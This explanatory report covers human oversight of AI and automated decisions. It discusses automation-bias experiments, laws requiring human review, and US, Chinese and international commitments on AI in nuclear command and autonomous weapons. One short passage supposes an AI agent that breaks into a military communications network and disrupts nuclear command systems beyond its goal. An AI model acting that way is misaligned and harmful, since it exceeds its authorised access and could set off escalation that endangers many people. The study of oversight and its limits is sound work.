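An official can lose control if she lacks just one of these five conditions. An expert with full authority but only ten seconds per case is mostly guessing. The last condition also depends on the city having another way to process claims. If switching off the software means nobody gets paid, the official will probably leave it on.

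### Six hundred cases in a shift

Time is the easiest condition to put into numbers. If the official receives 600 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, she has 48 seconds for each, without breaks. Suppose 5% of them, or 30, are wrong. If she catches 40% of those, she corrects 12 and misses the other 18.

The table varies the time and the catch rate. All the figures are illustrative, and a real office would have to measure its own.

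| Time per case | Shifts needed for 600 cases | Assumed catch rate | Errors caught | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 seconds | Half | 20% | 6 | 24 |
| 48 seconds | 1 | 40% | 12 | 18 |
| 48 seconds, with better training | 1 | 60% | 18 | 12 |
| 96 seconds | 2 | 60% | 18 | 12 |
| 4 minutes | 5 | 80% | 24 | 6 |

A city that bought the software to save labour would have to give back much of the saving to make the review worth having.

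The official can also make things worse by overturning some of the 570 correct recommendations. If she rejects 3% of them, she adds 17 errors to the 18 she missed. The city then makes 35 mistakes, five more than with no review. At a 40% catch rate, her review leaves the total number of mistakes unchanged if she overturns about 2% of the correct recommendations.

If the software were more accurate and only 1% of its recommendations were wrong, an error would come up about once every 80 minutes, and she might stop looking for them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments which found that people missed more errors when a system was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The city would still be better off, since only six errors would get through even if she caught none, but she would no longer be much of a safeguard.

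### Tracking and tracing

The five conditions concern the person at the screen, while Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask whether the whole system of people and machines responds to human reasons. They base two conditions for control over a machine on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an act if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is her own.

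The first is tracking. The system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if the reasons or facts were different. One image classifier appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. Its answers were mostly right, but it was tracking the wrong thing and would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

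The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how both can fail. In March 2018 a self-driving test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, so there was a human on the loop. US crash investigators found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that it was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever the computer was driving.

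Tracking clearly failed. Everyone involved had a reason to want the car to stop for a person in the road, but the software could recognise pedestrians only in places meant for them.

Tracing is harder to judge. Uber's engineers were in a position to know the software's limits, but they relied on the driver to make up for them. The driver, who was looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment, knew that watching the road was her job but may not have known how badly the software could fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, where each group has only half of the necessary understanding. If that is what happened at Uber, the car was outside meaningful human control even though a human could have braked.

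On their account, people can control a system without approving each of its actions. For example, if self-driving cars cope badly with cyclists, a city could keep the cars under control by giving cyclists separate lanes. Control also does not guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it, and so are officials who use a well-understood system to find dissidents. Diplomats may find this distinction useful, because rivals could agree on what control means without agreeing on what governments should do with it.

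The theory does not settle whose reasons count or how reliably a system must respond to them. Tracing is also difficult with today's AI models, because their own developers often cannot explain a particular answer.

### How often do people follow a machine that is wrong?

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine more than its reliability justifies. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

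In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the largest cross-national experiment on how people respond to AI advice, run in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After each answer, most participants received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their minds. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. People with the least background in AI switched after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among those who knew a little and fell to 16% among those who knew most. People seem to trust AI more when they know a little about it and to become more selective as they learn more.

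In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated people from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the civilians in 9.0%. When the analysis included only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimated rates were 8% and 18%. But both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. Military training may explain the cadets' lower rate of automation bias, though they also did much better in the practice rounds.

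Experiments with real chatbots have found much more deference. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a model instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned after each conversation whether they had been right, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time and one that was always right 67%. Without that feedback, the model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time. Conversations also persuaded people much more than bare answers did, which may be why participants in the aircraft experiments, who received a single recommendation, resisted it so often.

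AI advice can also stop people from admitting that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about obscure details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one of the five experiments, people answered "I don't know" 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a hundred-point scale. Small payments for correct answers and fines for wrong ones helped only partly. The results show how people react to bad advice but not how often they get it, since newer models answered many of the same questions correctly.

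In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave ran three experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer. In the first experiment, access to a chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when it was wrong. People distinguished only slightly between good and bad advice, accepting the chatbot's correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80%, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*.

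Professional training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in using such systems critically. Doctors offered advice with planted errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower than the others. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier study of 27 radiologists, in which even very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46% when a supposed AI product gave them a wrong rating of a mammogram.

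Not every study finds automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists four that did not, all of which used experts on tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers who had little reason to care whether a stranger would reoffend. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics, where notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help were indistinguishable from notes by doctors who did not. This suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot, but it is little evidence of what doctors do when the chatbot is wrong.

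Effort and warnings both affect how well people catch an AI system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes if correcting them took extra work. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors used ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors. Those who also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not. Better design can help, but the official in the housing office rarely finds out which of her decisions were wrong, and that feedback was the aid that worked best in Jones's experiments.

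### Can a rule requiring oversight make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without precisely defining "meaningful".

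Green argues that people mostly lack the ability to oversee algorithms, which all three approaches assume they have. Police in London judged a face-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do override risk-scoring software, but often to jail people it recommended releasing. A law against purely automated decisions may not help, because an agency can satisfy its wording by having someone approve each result without reading it.

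His second argument is that such rules do harm. They let an agency buy a faulty system, which it could not otherwise justify, as long as a human makes the final decision. When the system fails, the vendor and the agency's leaders can shift the blame to a junior employee who never had a realistic chance of catching the error.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm for serious decisions, an agency should have to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could not start using the algorithm without approval.

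His evidence predates today's chatbots, and the traffic-light trial suggests he was too pessimistic about what good design can achieve. But the trial also makes his demand for evidence more reasonable, because some forms of oversight evidently work better than others. Agencies could also test their reviewers continuously. At airports, software inserts pictures of imaginary weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A housing office could plant false recommendations in the same way and learn within weeks what share its reviewers catch.

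### What do civilian laws require?

The European Union, China and the United States regulate automated decisions in different ways.

| Rule | What it covers | What a human must do | What the affected person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems, such as many tools for hiring, credit and policing | Oversee the system, with the ability to understand, override and stop it | Nothing under this article; another gives a right to an explanation |
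| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Decisions by machine alone with legal or similarly serious effects | Take part in the decision, unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows full automation | Usually human review and a chance to contest the result |
| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | Automated decisions that use personal data | Nothing, unless the person objects | An explanation of decisions with a major effect, and the right to refuse one made by machine alone |
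| United States | Depends on the agency, state and sector | No general federal duty | No general federal right |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to meeting the five conditions. Developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard the output and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For most systems that identify people by face or another bodily feature, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to decide each case, and it sets no minimum time for a review. Lawmakers have postponed it until at least December 2027.

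Article 22 has the weakness that Green describes, because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice reduced the problem in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank can no longer avoid the article just by having a clerk approve the score's result. China's Article 24 also refers to decisions made only by automated means, and people are unlikely to object to software they do not know about.

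In the United States, courts and agencies have mostly relied on discretion. The supreme courts of Indiana, in 2010, and Wisconsin, in 2016, allowed judges to consult risk scores in sentencing as long as the judges remained free to disagree with them. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to provide human oversight and a way to appeal when "high-impact" AI affects people's rights or safety, but agencies can grant themselves waivers. California's rules for businesses, which apply from January 2027, are more exact, and count a human as involved in a decision only if she knows how to interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result.

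A criminal judgment is the only important decision that the EU, China and the United States all clearly reserve for people. EU lawmakers wrote in the preamble to the AI Act that AI may support judges but a human must make the final decision. China's Supreme People's Court told courts in 2022 that AI must never replace the judge, who stays responsible for the ruling. The two American cases also rest on the assumption that a human judge makes the final decision.

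The major powers' rules have much less in common outside the courtroom. In medicine, for example, China has barred AI from issuing prescriptions automatically since 2022, while Utah began a trial in January 2026 that lets an AI system renew some prescriptions without a doctor.

A broader clause in UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation allows people to hand over control in limited contexts, but "as a rule, life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems". The words "as a rule" leave room for exceptions. An implanted defibrillator, for example, decides within seconds whether to shock a failing heart, and nobody would want it to wait for a doctor. But a government could also rely on the exception elsewhere without openly rejecting the rule. States have negotiated separately about weapons and nuclear command, where the exception would be most dangerous.

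### Keeping the power to decide but no longer using it

A person can also lose agency slowly, with no change in her formal powers. Psychologists use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task to a tool, as an accountant does with a calculator while still knowing what she is calculating and why. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave distinguishes this from "cognitive surrender", in which the machine decides and the person adopts its decision as her own without noticing. The article warns that workers who routinely defer may lose the ability to judge for themselves, and that nobody will notice the loss until they need that ability.

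There is some evidence that this happens. In 2025 doctors at four Polish centres reported finding precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies done without AI before the centres introduced AI assistance for other examinations, and in 22% afterwards. This was not a randomised trial, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may explain part of the drop.

Existing laws barely address the loss of skill and judgement that can come from relying on software. An official who thinks hard and agrees with the software leaves the same record as one who has stopped thinking, and both satisfy a rule that a human must make the final decision. If nobody in a housing office can still assess a claim by hand, being able to switch off the software is little use. Employers could have staff handle some cases without AI, as airline pilots practise flying by hand, or record their own view before seeing the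 software's output.

Tsinghua scholar Xue Lan is fairly optimistic about this. In his Pekingnology interview, he says that cognitive offloading may lead people to hand everything over to technology, but that those who master the tools and stay curious and creative need not fear that AI will make these qualities obsolete. This may be true of his students, but it is less convincing for an employee who has 48 seconds per case and little opportunity to be curious.

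### Should value judgements always stay with people?

Xue also holds that decisions involving human judgement, especially value judgements, must never be delegated to AI. For example, a model can estimate the odds that a painful treatment will add two months to a patient's life, but whether to continue is her choice because it depends on what those months are worth to her.

One objection to requiring human control is that human judgement is sometimes worse than AI's. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to an AI model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors and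 AI together still did not clearly beat AI alone. If these results hold for real patients, requiring doctors to always have the final word on a diagnosis could lead to avoidable deaths.

People can be worse than machines at value judgements as well as at diagnosis, which Xue could say his rule does not cover because it is a question of fact. Green cites evidence that American judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Human reviewers also do not reliably correct a biased machine. In an experiment reported by the EU Policy Lab (2025), about 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI system as one designed to be fair. The fair system reduced bias against women more than human oversight of the unfair one did.

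Facts and values are also hard to separate inside a machine. Software that predicts which children are in danger needs a threshold for sending a social worker. A low threshold means visits to many innocent families, and a high one means missing some children who need help. Data alone cannot settle how many needless visits are acceptable to find one child in danger, so someone has to make that value judgement, often an engineer who does not realise she is making it.

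Xue's rule is most persuasive for choices of this kind. Elected officials could set the threshold, publish it and answer for it, while the software applies it more consistently than tired people would. This would put human judgement where there is time for it. The social worker would still need some discretion to make exceptions, because a family may have circumstances that nobody thought of when setting the threshold.

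## What have states promised about AI in war and nuclear command?

The United States and China promised in 2024 that a human would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Promises about other weapons are weaker. The laws of war apply to AI, but no treaty expressly requires a person to control an attack. Nobody has published the text of the military commitment that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit. In November 2026, 128 states agreed to spend two years drafting rules on autonomous weapons, but they did not decide whether the rules would be binding.

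### Who decides to use a nuclear weapon?

The United States, the United Kingdom and France made the earliest joint pledge, in a paper for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their official summaries of the meeting, which makes it firmer than anything Trump and Xi have said about AI and war. But it is narrower than the 2022 pledge, in which the three Western powers promised human involvement in informing the decision as well as in making it. China has not made that broader promise.

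The Lima statement also dates from Biden's presidency, and Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Congress gave the American side of the promise some protection against changes of president in December 2024, when it made US policy say that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders.

Russia has made no comparable pledge about AI. Its nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but doesn't address what machines may do before or after he decides. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack had destroyed the leadership. Former Soviet officers have said a small crew in a bunker would still have to act. Poseidon, a newer nuclear-armed underwater drone, is meant to cross an ocean by itself, and it is unclear whether anyone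 could recall it on the way.

India addressed this question in 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. India shares the conviction that human judgement must remain central to nuclear decisions, according to *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (Ballawar, 2026).

### What does the nuclear promise leave open?

A decision to launch comes near the end of a long process. Satellites and radars detect something, software classifies it, officers judge whether the warning is real, and advisers give the leader a few options. After the leader chooses, crews carry out the order. The Lima statement clearly covers the leader's choice but doesn't specify whether AI may do any of the earlier work.

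Even when a human makes the final decision, the analysis done beforehand can determine it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought that a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. If an AI system had instead combined the satellite data with other intelligence and reported an attack with 97% confidence, Petrov would still have decided what to do, but he would have had less reason to doubt the warning.

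Time pressure makes this worse. A missile launched from the other side of the world arrives in about half an hour, and after officers have checked the warning, a leader may have less than ten minutes to decide. The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles before incoming ones hit them, and the US Defense Department says China is building a similar capability. A leader with a few minutes and a single recommendation from a machine has the authority to decide but little basis for disagreeing, and people under such pressure tend to defer to the machine.

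Chinese experts and officials have expressed similar worries. At a meeting of an unofficial US–China dialogue, Lu Chuanying of Tsinghua University said that AI would deliver better information very fast but also create uncertainty that could lead to escalation (Xu 2025, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*). China warned in a 2021 official paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

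AI may still have a role in early warning. A well-tested model might recognise sunlight on clouds and prevent a false alarm. The United States already tries to confirm an attack with two kinds of sensor, normally satellites and radar, because one fault is unlikely to affect both. A useful addition to the Lima statement would be a promise that the two confirmations never depend on the same AI model. Otherwise a single error could produce two warnings that appear independent.

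The statement also doesn't cover conventional operations that affect nuclear command. An AI agent that broke into a military communications network to delay supply orders might disable part of a nuclear command system that used the same network. The state under attack might then think a nuclear strike was coming, although no one had decided to use a nuclear weapon.

### Why did nuclear powers vote against human control?

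In late 2025, Mexico proposed a UN General Assembly resolution that covered more of the process. In the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), members demanded human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems", which include the warning and messaging networks. They urged nuclear states to publish policies under which AI would not "autonomously initiate" decisions on nuclear use, and to tell other governments how they carried out those policies, as far as national security allowed.

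The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025, and the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) gives the result as 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. China did not oppose the draft in committee and evidently abstained, since RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

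These votes are weak evidence that the nuclear powers want machines to launch missiles. In the preamble, the Assembly took note of the Lima statement and of the French and British pledge, so France and the United Kingdom voted against a text that recognised their own policy. They may have objected to other states making demands about their command systems, or to being asked to publish more about them. Even so, no nuclear power voted for the broader version of a principle that several had already announced. The subject is on the agenda of the Assembly's current session, but no record of a new vote had been found by 6 December 2026.

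### What did Trump and Xi agree about military action?

The newer commitment, on military action in general, rests on Bessent's interview with CNBC on 20 November. He first asked for human involvement in "any" military decision, then ruled out autonomy only in "major" actions. His third version, which AsiaOne also quotes, was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This version is the narrowest because it requires a person only at the start of an operation.

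Neither government has published a text, and China is not known to have confirmed or denied Bessent's account. Its silence is hard to interpret. A denial would be awkward because China's president had just called for human control, but confirming the account would commit China to an American minister's wording. Without an agreed text, each government can keep describing the conversation in its own way until an incident forces them to compare accounts.

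Three cases show how much depends on the words "involved", "major" and "autonomous".

| Case | Is a human "involved"? | Is it "major"? | Is the AI "autonomous"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone finds and destroys one truck without asking | Yes, if launching the drone counts | Probably not | Yes, in choosing the target |
| A ship's defences shoot down an incoming missile in seconds | Yes, if switching on automatic mode counts | Usually not, unless the target turns out to be an airliner | Yes, once someone has switched it on |
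| An army attacks along a 200-kilometre front, using AI to pick targets | Yes, because leaders order the attack | Yes | Not in starting it, but perhaps in much of what follows |

The drone strike would break only the first version of the promise, and only if "involved" meant approving the target. But a thousand strikes on trucks in one night could together be a major operation, even if no single strike was. A small attack can also have very large consequences, for example if a drone kills a defence minister.

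Few governments would give up automatic missile defence, because a person may not have time to approve each shot. But these systems can misidentify targets. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British aircraft and a US Navy aircraft, killing three airmen, after the system had classified them as missiles. More human involvement does not always prevent such mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, not diving to attack.

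Of the three cases, only the offensive is certainly major. The promise also makes the least difference there, because no government is known to want a machine that starts a war by itself. A general could sign one order, leave AI to choose 5,000 targets, and still comply with Bessent's last version.

The most dangerous situation lies between these cases. Two uncrewed patrol boats might fire on each other and nearby drones might join in. Each side's commanders would then discover that they were already in a battle, even though no single step was a major operation launched by a machine.

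Xu reports that experts from the two countries published a shared glossary of AI terms in August 2024, through an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The participants compare each side's definitions and the reasons behind them. Officials could ask them to clarify "major", perhaps by listing actions such as firing first or striking another state's territory, because a list would be harder to misread than a definition, though cruder.

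### Which autonomous weapons would each government forbid?

An autonomous weapon is usually one that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

American policy permits autonomous weapons. The 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may do this by choosing the area, target type and duration of a mission, without approving each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when the need is urgent.

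China has said that it wants to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. In a paper of 2022, it listed five features of such a weapon:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes in or controls any part of its mission;
- nobody can stop it after it starts;
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets;
- it learns by itself in ways that exceed human expectations.

If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, adding a stop button would make it acceptable. Armies would have little use for a weapon with all five, because it would be as likely to kill their own soldiers as the enemy's.

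Russia argues that existing law already governs autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in Geneva, Russia cited its own earlier paper, in which it said that talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. India has called a binding treaty premature and voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023. The United Kingdom and Japan have said they will not develop weapons that operate without meaningful human involvement, but these are national policies that a later government could change.

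The European Union's members agree that humans should keep control over the use of force, but some have pushed harder than others for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belong to the seven-state group that has led the campaign for one, along with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Many supporters want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), for example, wants to ban those that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It wants limits on the others' targets and on where and for how long they are used.

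To see the differences more clearly, suppose that enemy jamming cuts a small attack drone's radio link. The drone then searches ten square kilometres for half an hour and strikes whatever matches its target list.

| Position | Would it forbid this drone? |
|---|---|
| United States | No, if it passes review and commanders understand how it behaves |
| China | Almost certainly not, because the drone has a limited list of targets and does not change by itself |
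| Russia | No, unless an attack broke existing law |
| India | No, unless an attack broke existing law |
| ICRC and many treaty supporters | Yes, if the list includes people; otherwise they would limit how armies use it |

The United States and China are both acquiring weapons that could work in roughly this way. Through its Replicator programme, the Pentagon set out in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, including attack drones, within two years. China displayed uncrewed combat aircraft and submarines at a military parade in September 2025. Neither country has published enough to show how much these machines can decide alone. The American, Chinese, Russian and Indian positions would not forbid any weapon that the United States or China is known to be building.

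The supporters' proposals would restrict some of these weapons, mostly by regulating their use. A change of settings may allow a drone that needed human permission to attack without it, and an inspector would learn very little about this from looking at the airframe.

### The summits and the votes

Governments have addressed military AI at a series of summits, in an American-led declaration and at the UN General Assembly. All the texts in this table are soft law.

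| Text | Support | Major powers that opposed it or stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague summit, February 2023 | About 60 states, including the US and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
| US-led political declaration, final text November 2023 | 58 states by late 2024 | China, Russia, India |
| First Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining | Russia and India opposed; China abstained |
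| Blueprint for action, Seoul summit, September 2024 | 61 states at the time, including the US | China, Russia |
| Assembly resolution on military AI, committee vote, November 2025 | 166 for, 5 against, 5 abstaining | US and Russia opposed |
| Summit declaration, A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states attending | US, China |

The US-led declaration is more specific than most of these texts. States that endorse it say they will train the people who use military AI, test systems throughout their life and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. An early draft included the 2022 nuclear pledge, but the final version left it out. The Seoul blueprint restored the pledge a year later. More than 50 states without nuclear weapons have therefore accepted it, but China has not.

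The American position has changed most. The Biden administration wrote the declaration, endorsed the first two summit texts and voted for the Assembly's first resolution on military AI in 2024. A year later, under Trump, the United States voted against the next one, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. This fits Trump's general opposition to global rules for AI. China endorsed the summit text in The Hague but not those in Seoul and A Coruña. It has long preferred the United Nations as a forum, but that alone does not explain why it endorsed only the first text.

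The 2025 vote led to a meeting of governments and non-governmental organisations in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that this "informal exchange" was the first gathering on the subject under UN auspices. Support for action on autonomous weapons has also stayed broad, though a lack of majority support has never been the obstacle. In the latest count, from this autumn, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution on these weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

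### Geneva: from "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The states best able to build autonomous weapons have discussed them in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties include the United States, China, Russia and India, and they decide by consensus, so any party can block a text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted the parties to start negotiating binding rules by the end of 2026.

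Russia blocked the agenda at the start of the convention's review conference, which opened on 16 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the drafting that followed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies confirm the outcome and the dispute over wording.

Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol (a supplementary treaty) by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its main terms in brackets to mark them as disputed. Some wanted to "consider and formulate" an instrument instead of negotiating a protocol. On Friday someone proposed a "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the convention is itself a framework with five protocols. Supporters then gave up one element after another, until the draft described only an instrument with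 "binding and non-binding elements".

At about two in the morning on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the other phrase was gone. Delegates said the head of the Russian team claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

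The conference gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. States will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that the work should show which weapons the laws of war already forbid and which ones states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

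Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) names the United States and Israel alongside Russia as opponents of a binding mandate, and puts the number of states in favour at about 100. Jurist reports that the American delegation preferred voluntary norms. Neither report names China as an opponent. China's narrow definition would let it support a ban while giving up little.

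Observers disagree about the value of the result. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that it could also be seen as falling short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Campaigners said the decision merely postponed the problem.

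For now, the sceptics have the stronger case. The change of verb matters less than the consensus rule, because any of the 128 parties can still block the text in 2028 or accept it only if it is voluntary. The convention's members have also passed no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

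But one of their last successes was a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently, agreed before any army had used such weapons widely. The United States, China and Russia all joined it. Unlike autonomous weapons, blinding lasers had limited military value and were easy to define. A ban on one narrow type of autonomous weapon, such as those that nobody can switch off, might still have a similar chance of success.

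Løvold concludes that states serious about rules must now seek them elsewhere. Groups of states have done this before, writing separate treaties to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after talks under the convention disappointed them. The United States, China and Russia joined neither. The mine ban still did much good, since most countries stopped making and selling the weapons, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states withdrew in 2025 and 2026 because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers could have clear and strict rules, but its members might face the same doubts if a neighbour outside it were using the weapons against them.

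### Would human control lose a war?

Military planners object that a side which waits for people to decide will lose to one that doesn't. If fifty drones approach a ship at once, the crew cannot examine each one. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish the attack alone is more likely to hit its target. Each government also fears that its rival will automate first. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Lonergan notes.

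Supporters of human control reply that a fast mistake may harm both sides more than a slow response would harm one of them. Which argument is stronger depends on how many alarms are real, as a simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows.

Suppose that in a tense year without war, ships of two rival navies record 10,000 close approaches by the other side's craft, two of which are real attacks. A defence system that raises a false alarm in one of every thousand harmless approaches will raise about ten false alarms, along with two true ones. If it fires automatically, it will attack innocent craft about ten times, and any of those attacks might start a war. If an officer checks each alarm first and catches eight of the ten mistakes, only two wrongful attacks remain. Even if the navy loses a ship in each real attack because of the delay, that is probably better than risking an unnecessary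 war ten times.

In a war, 2,000 of the 10,000 approaches might be real attacks, and the same system would then raise about eight false alarms. If an officer's delay let even one in twenty of those attacks succeed, the navy would lose 100 ships. No navy would accept that loss to prevent eight mistakes, particularly when the two countries are already fighting.

The objection about speed is therefore strong for defence in wartime but weak for the first shot in a crisis. It is also weak for nuclear weapons, at least for states with submarines that can survive an attack and retaliate days later. Such a state gains little by having a machine retaliate within minutes of a warning, and a false warning could then start a nuclear war.

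Uncrewed machines can sometimes reduce the risk of escalation. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. Trump called off a retaliatory strike that he had been told might kill about 150 people, saying this was out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He would have been under much more pressure to strike if a pilot had died. However, the drone was unarmed and flown by remote control, and Trump had time to reconsider. If it had been armed and permitted to return fire, he might not have had that choice.

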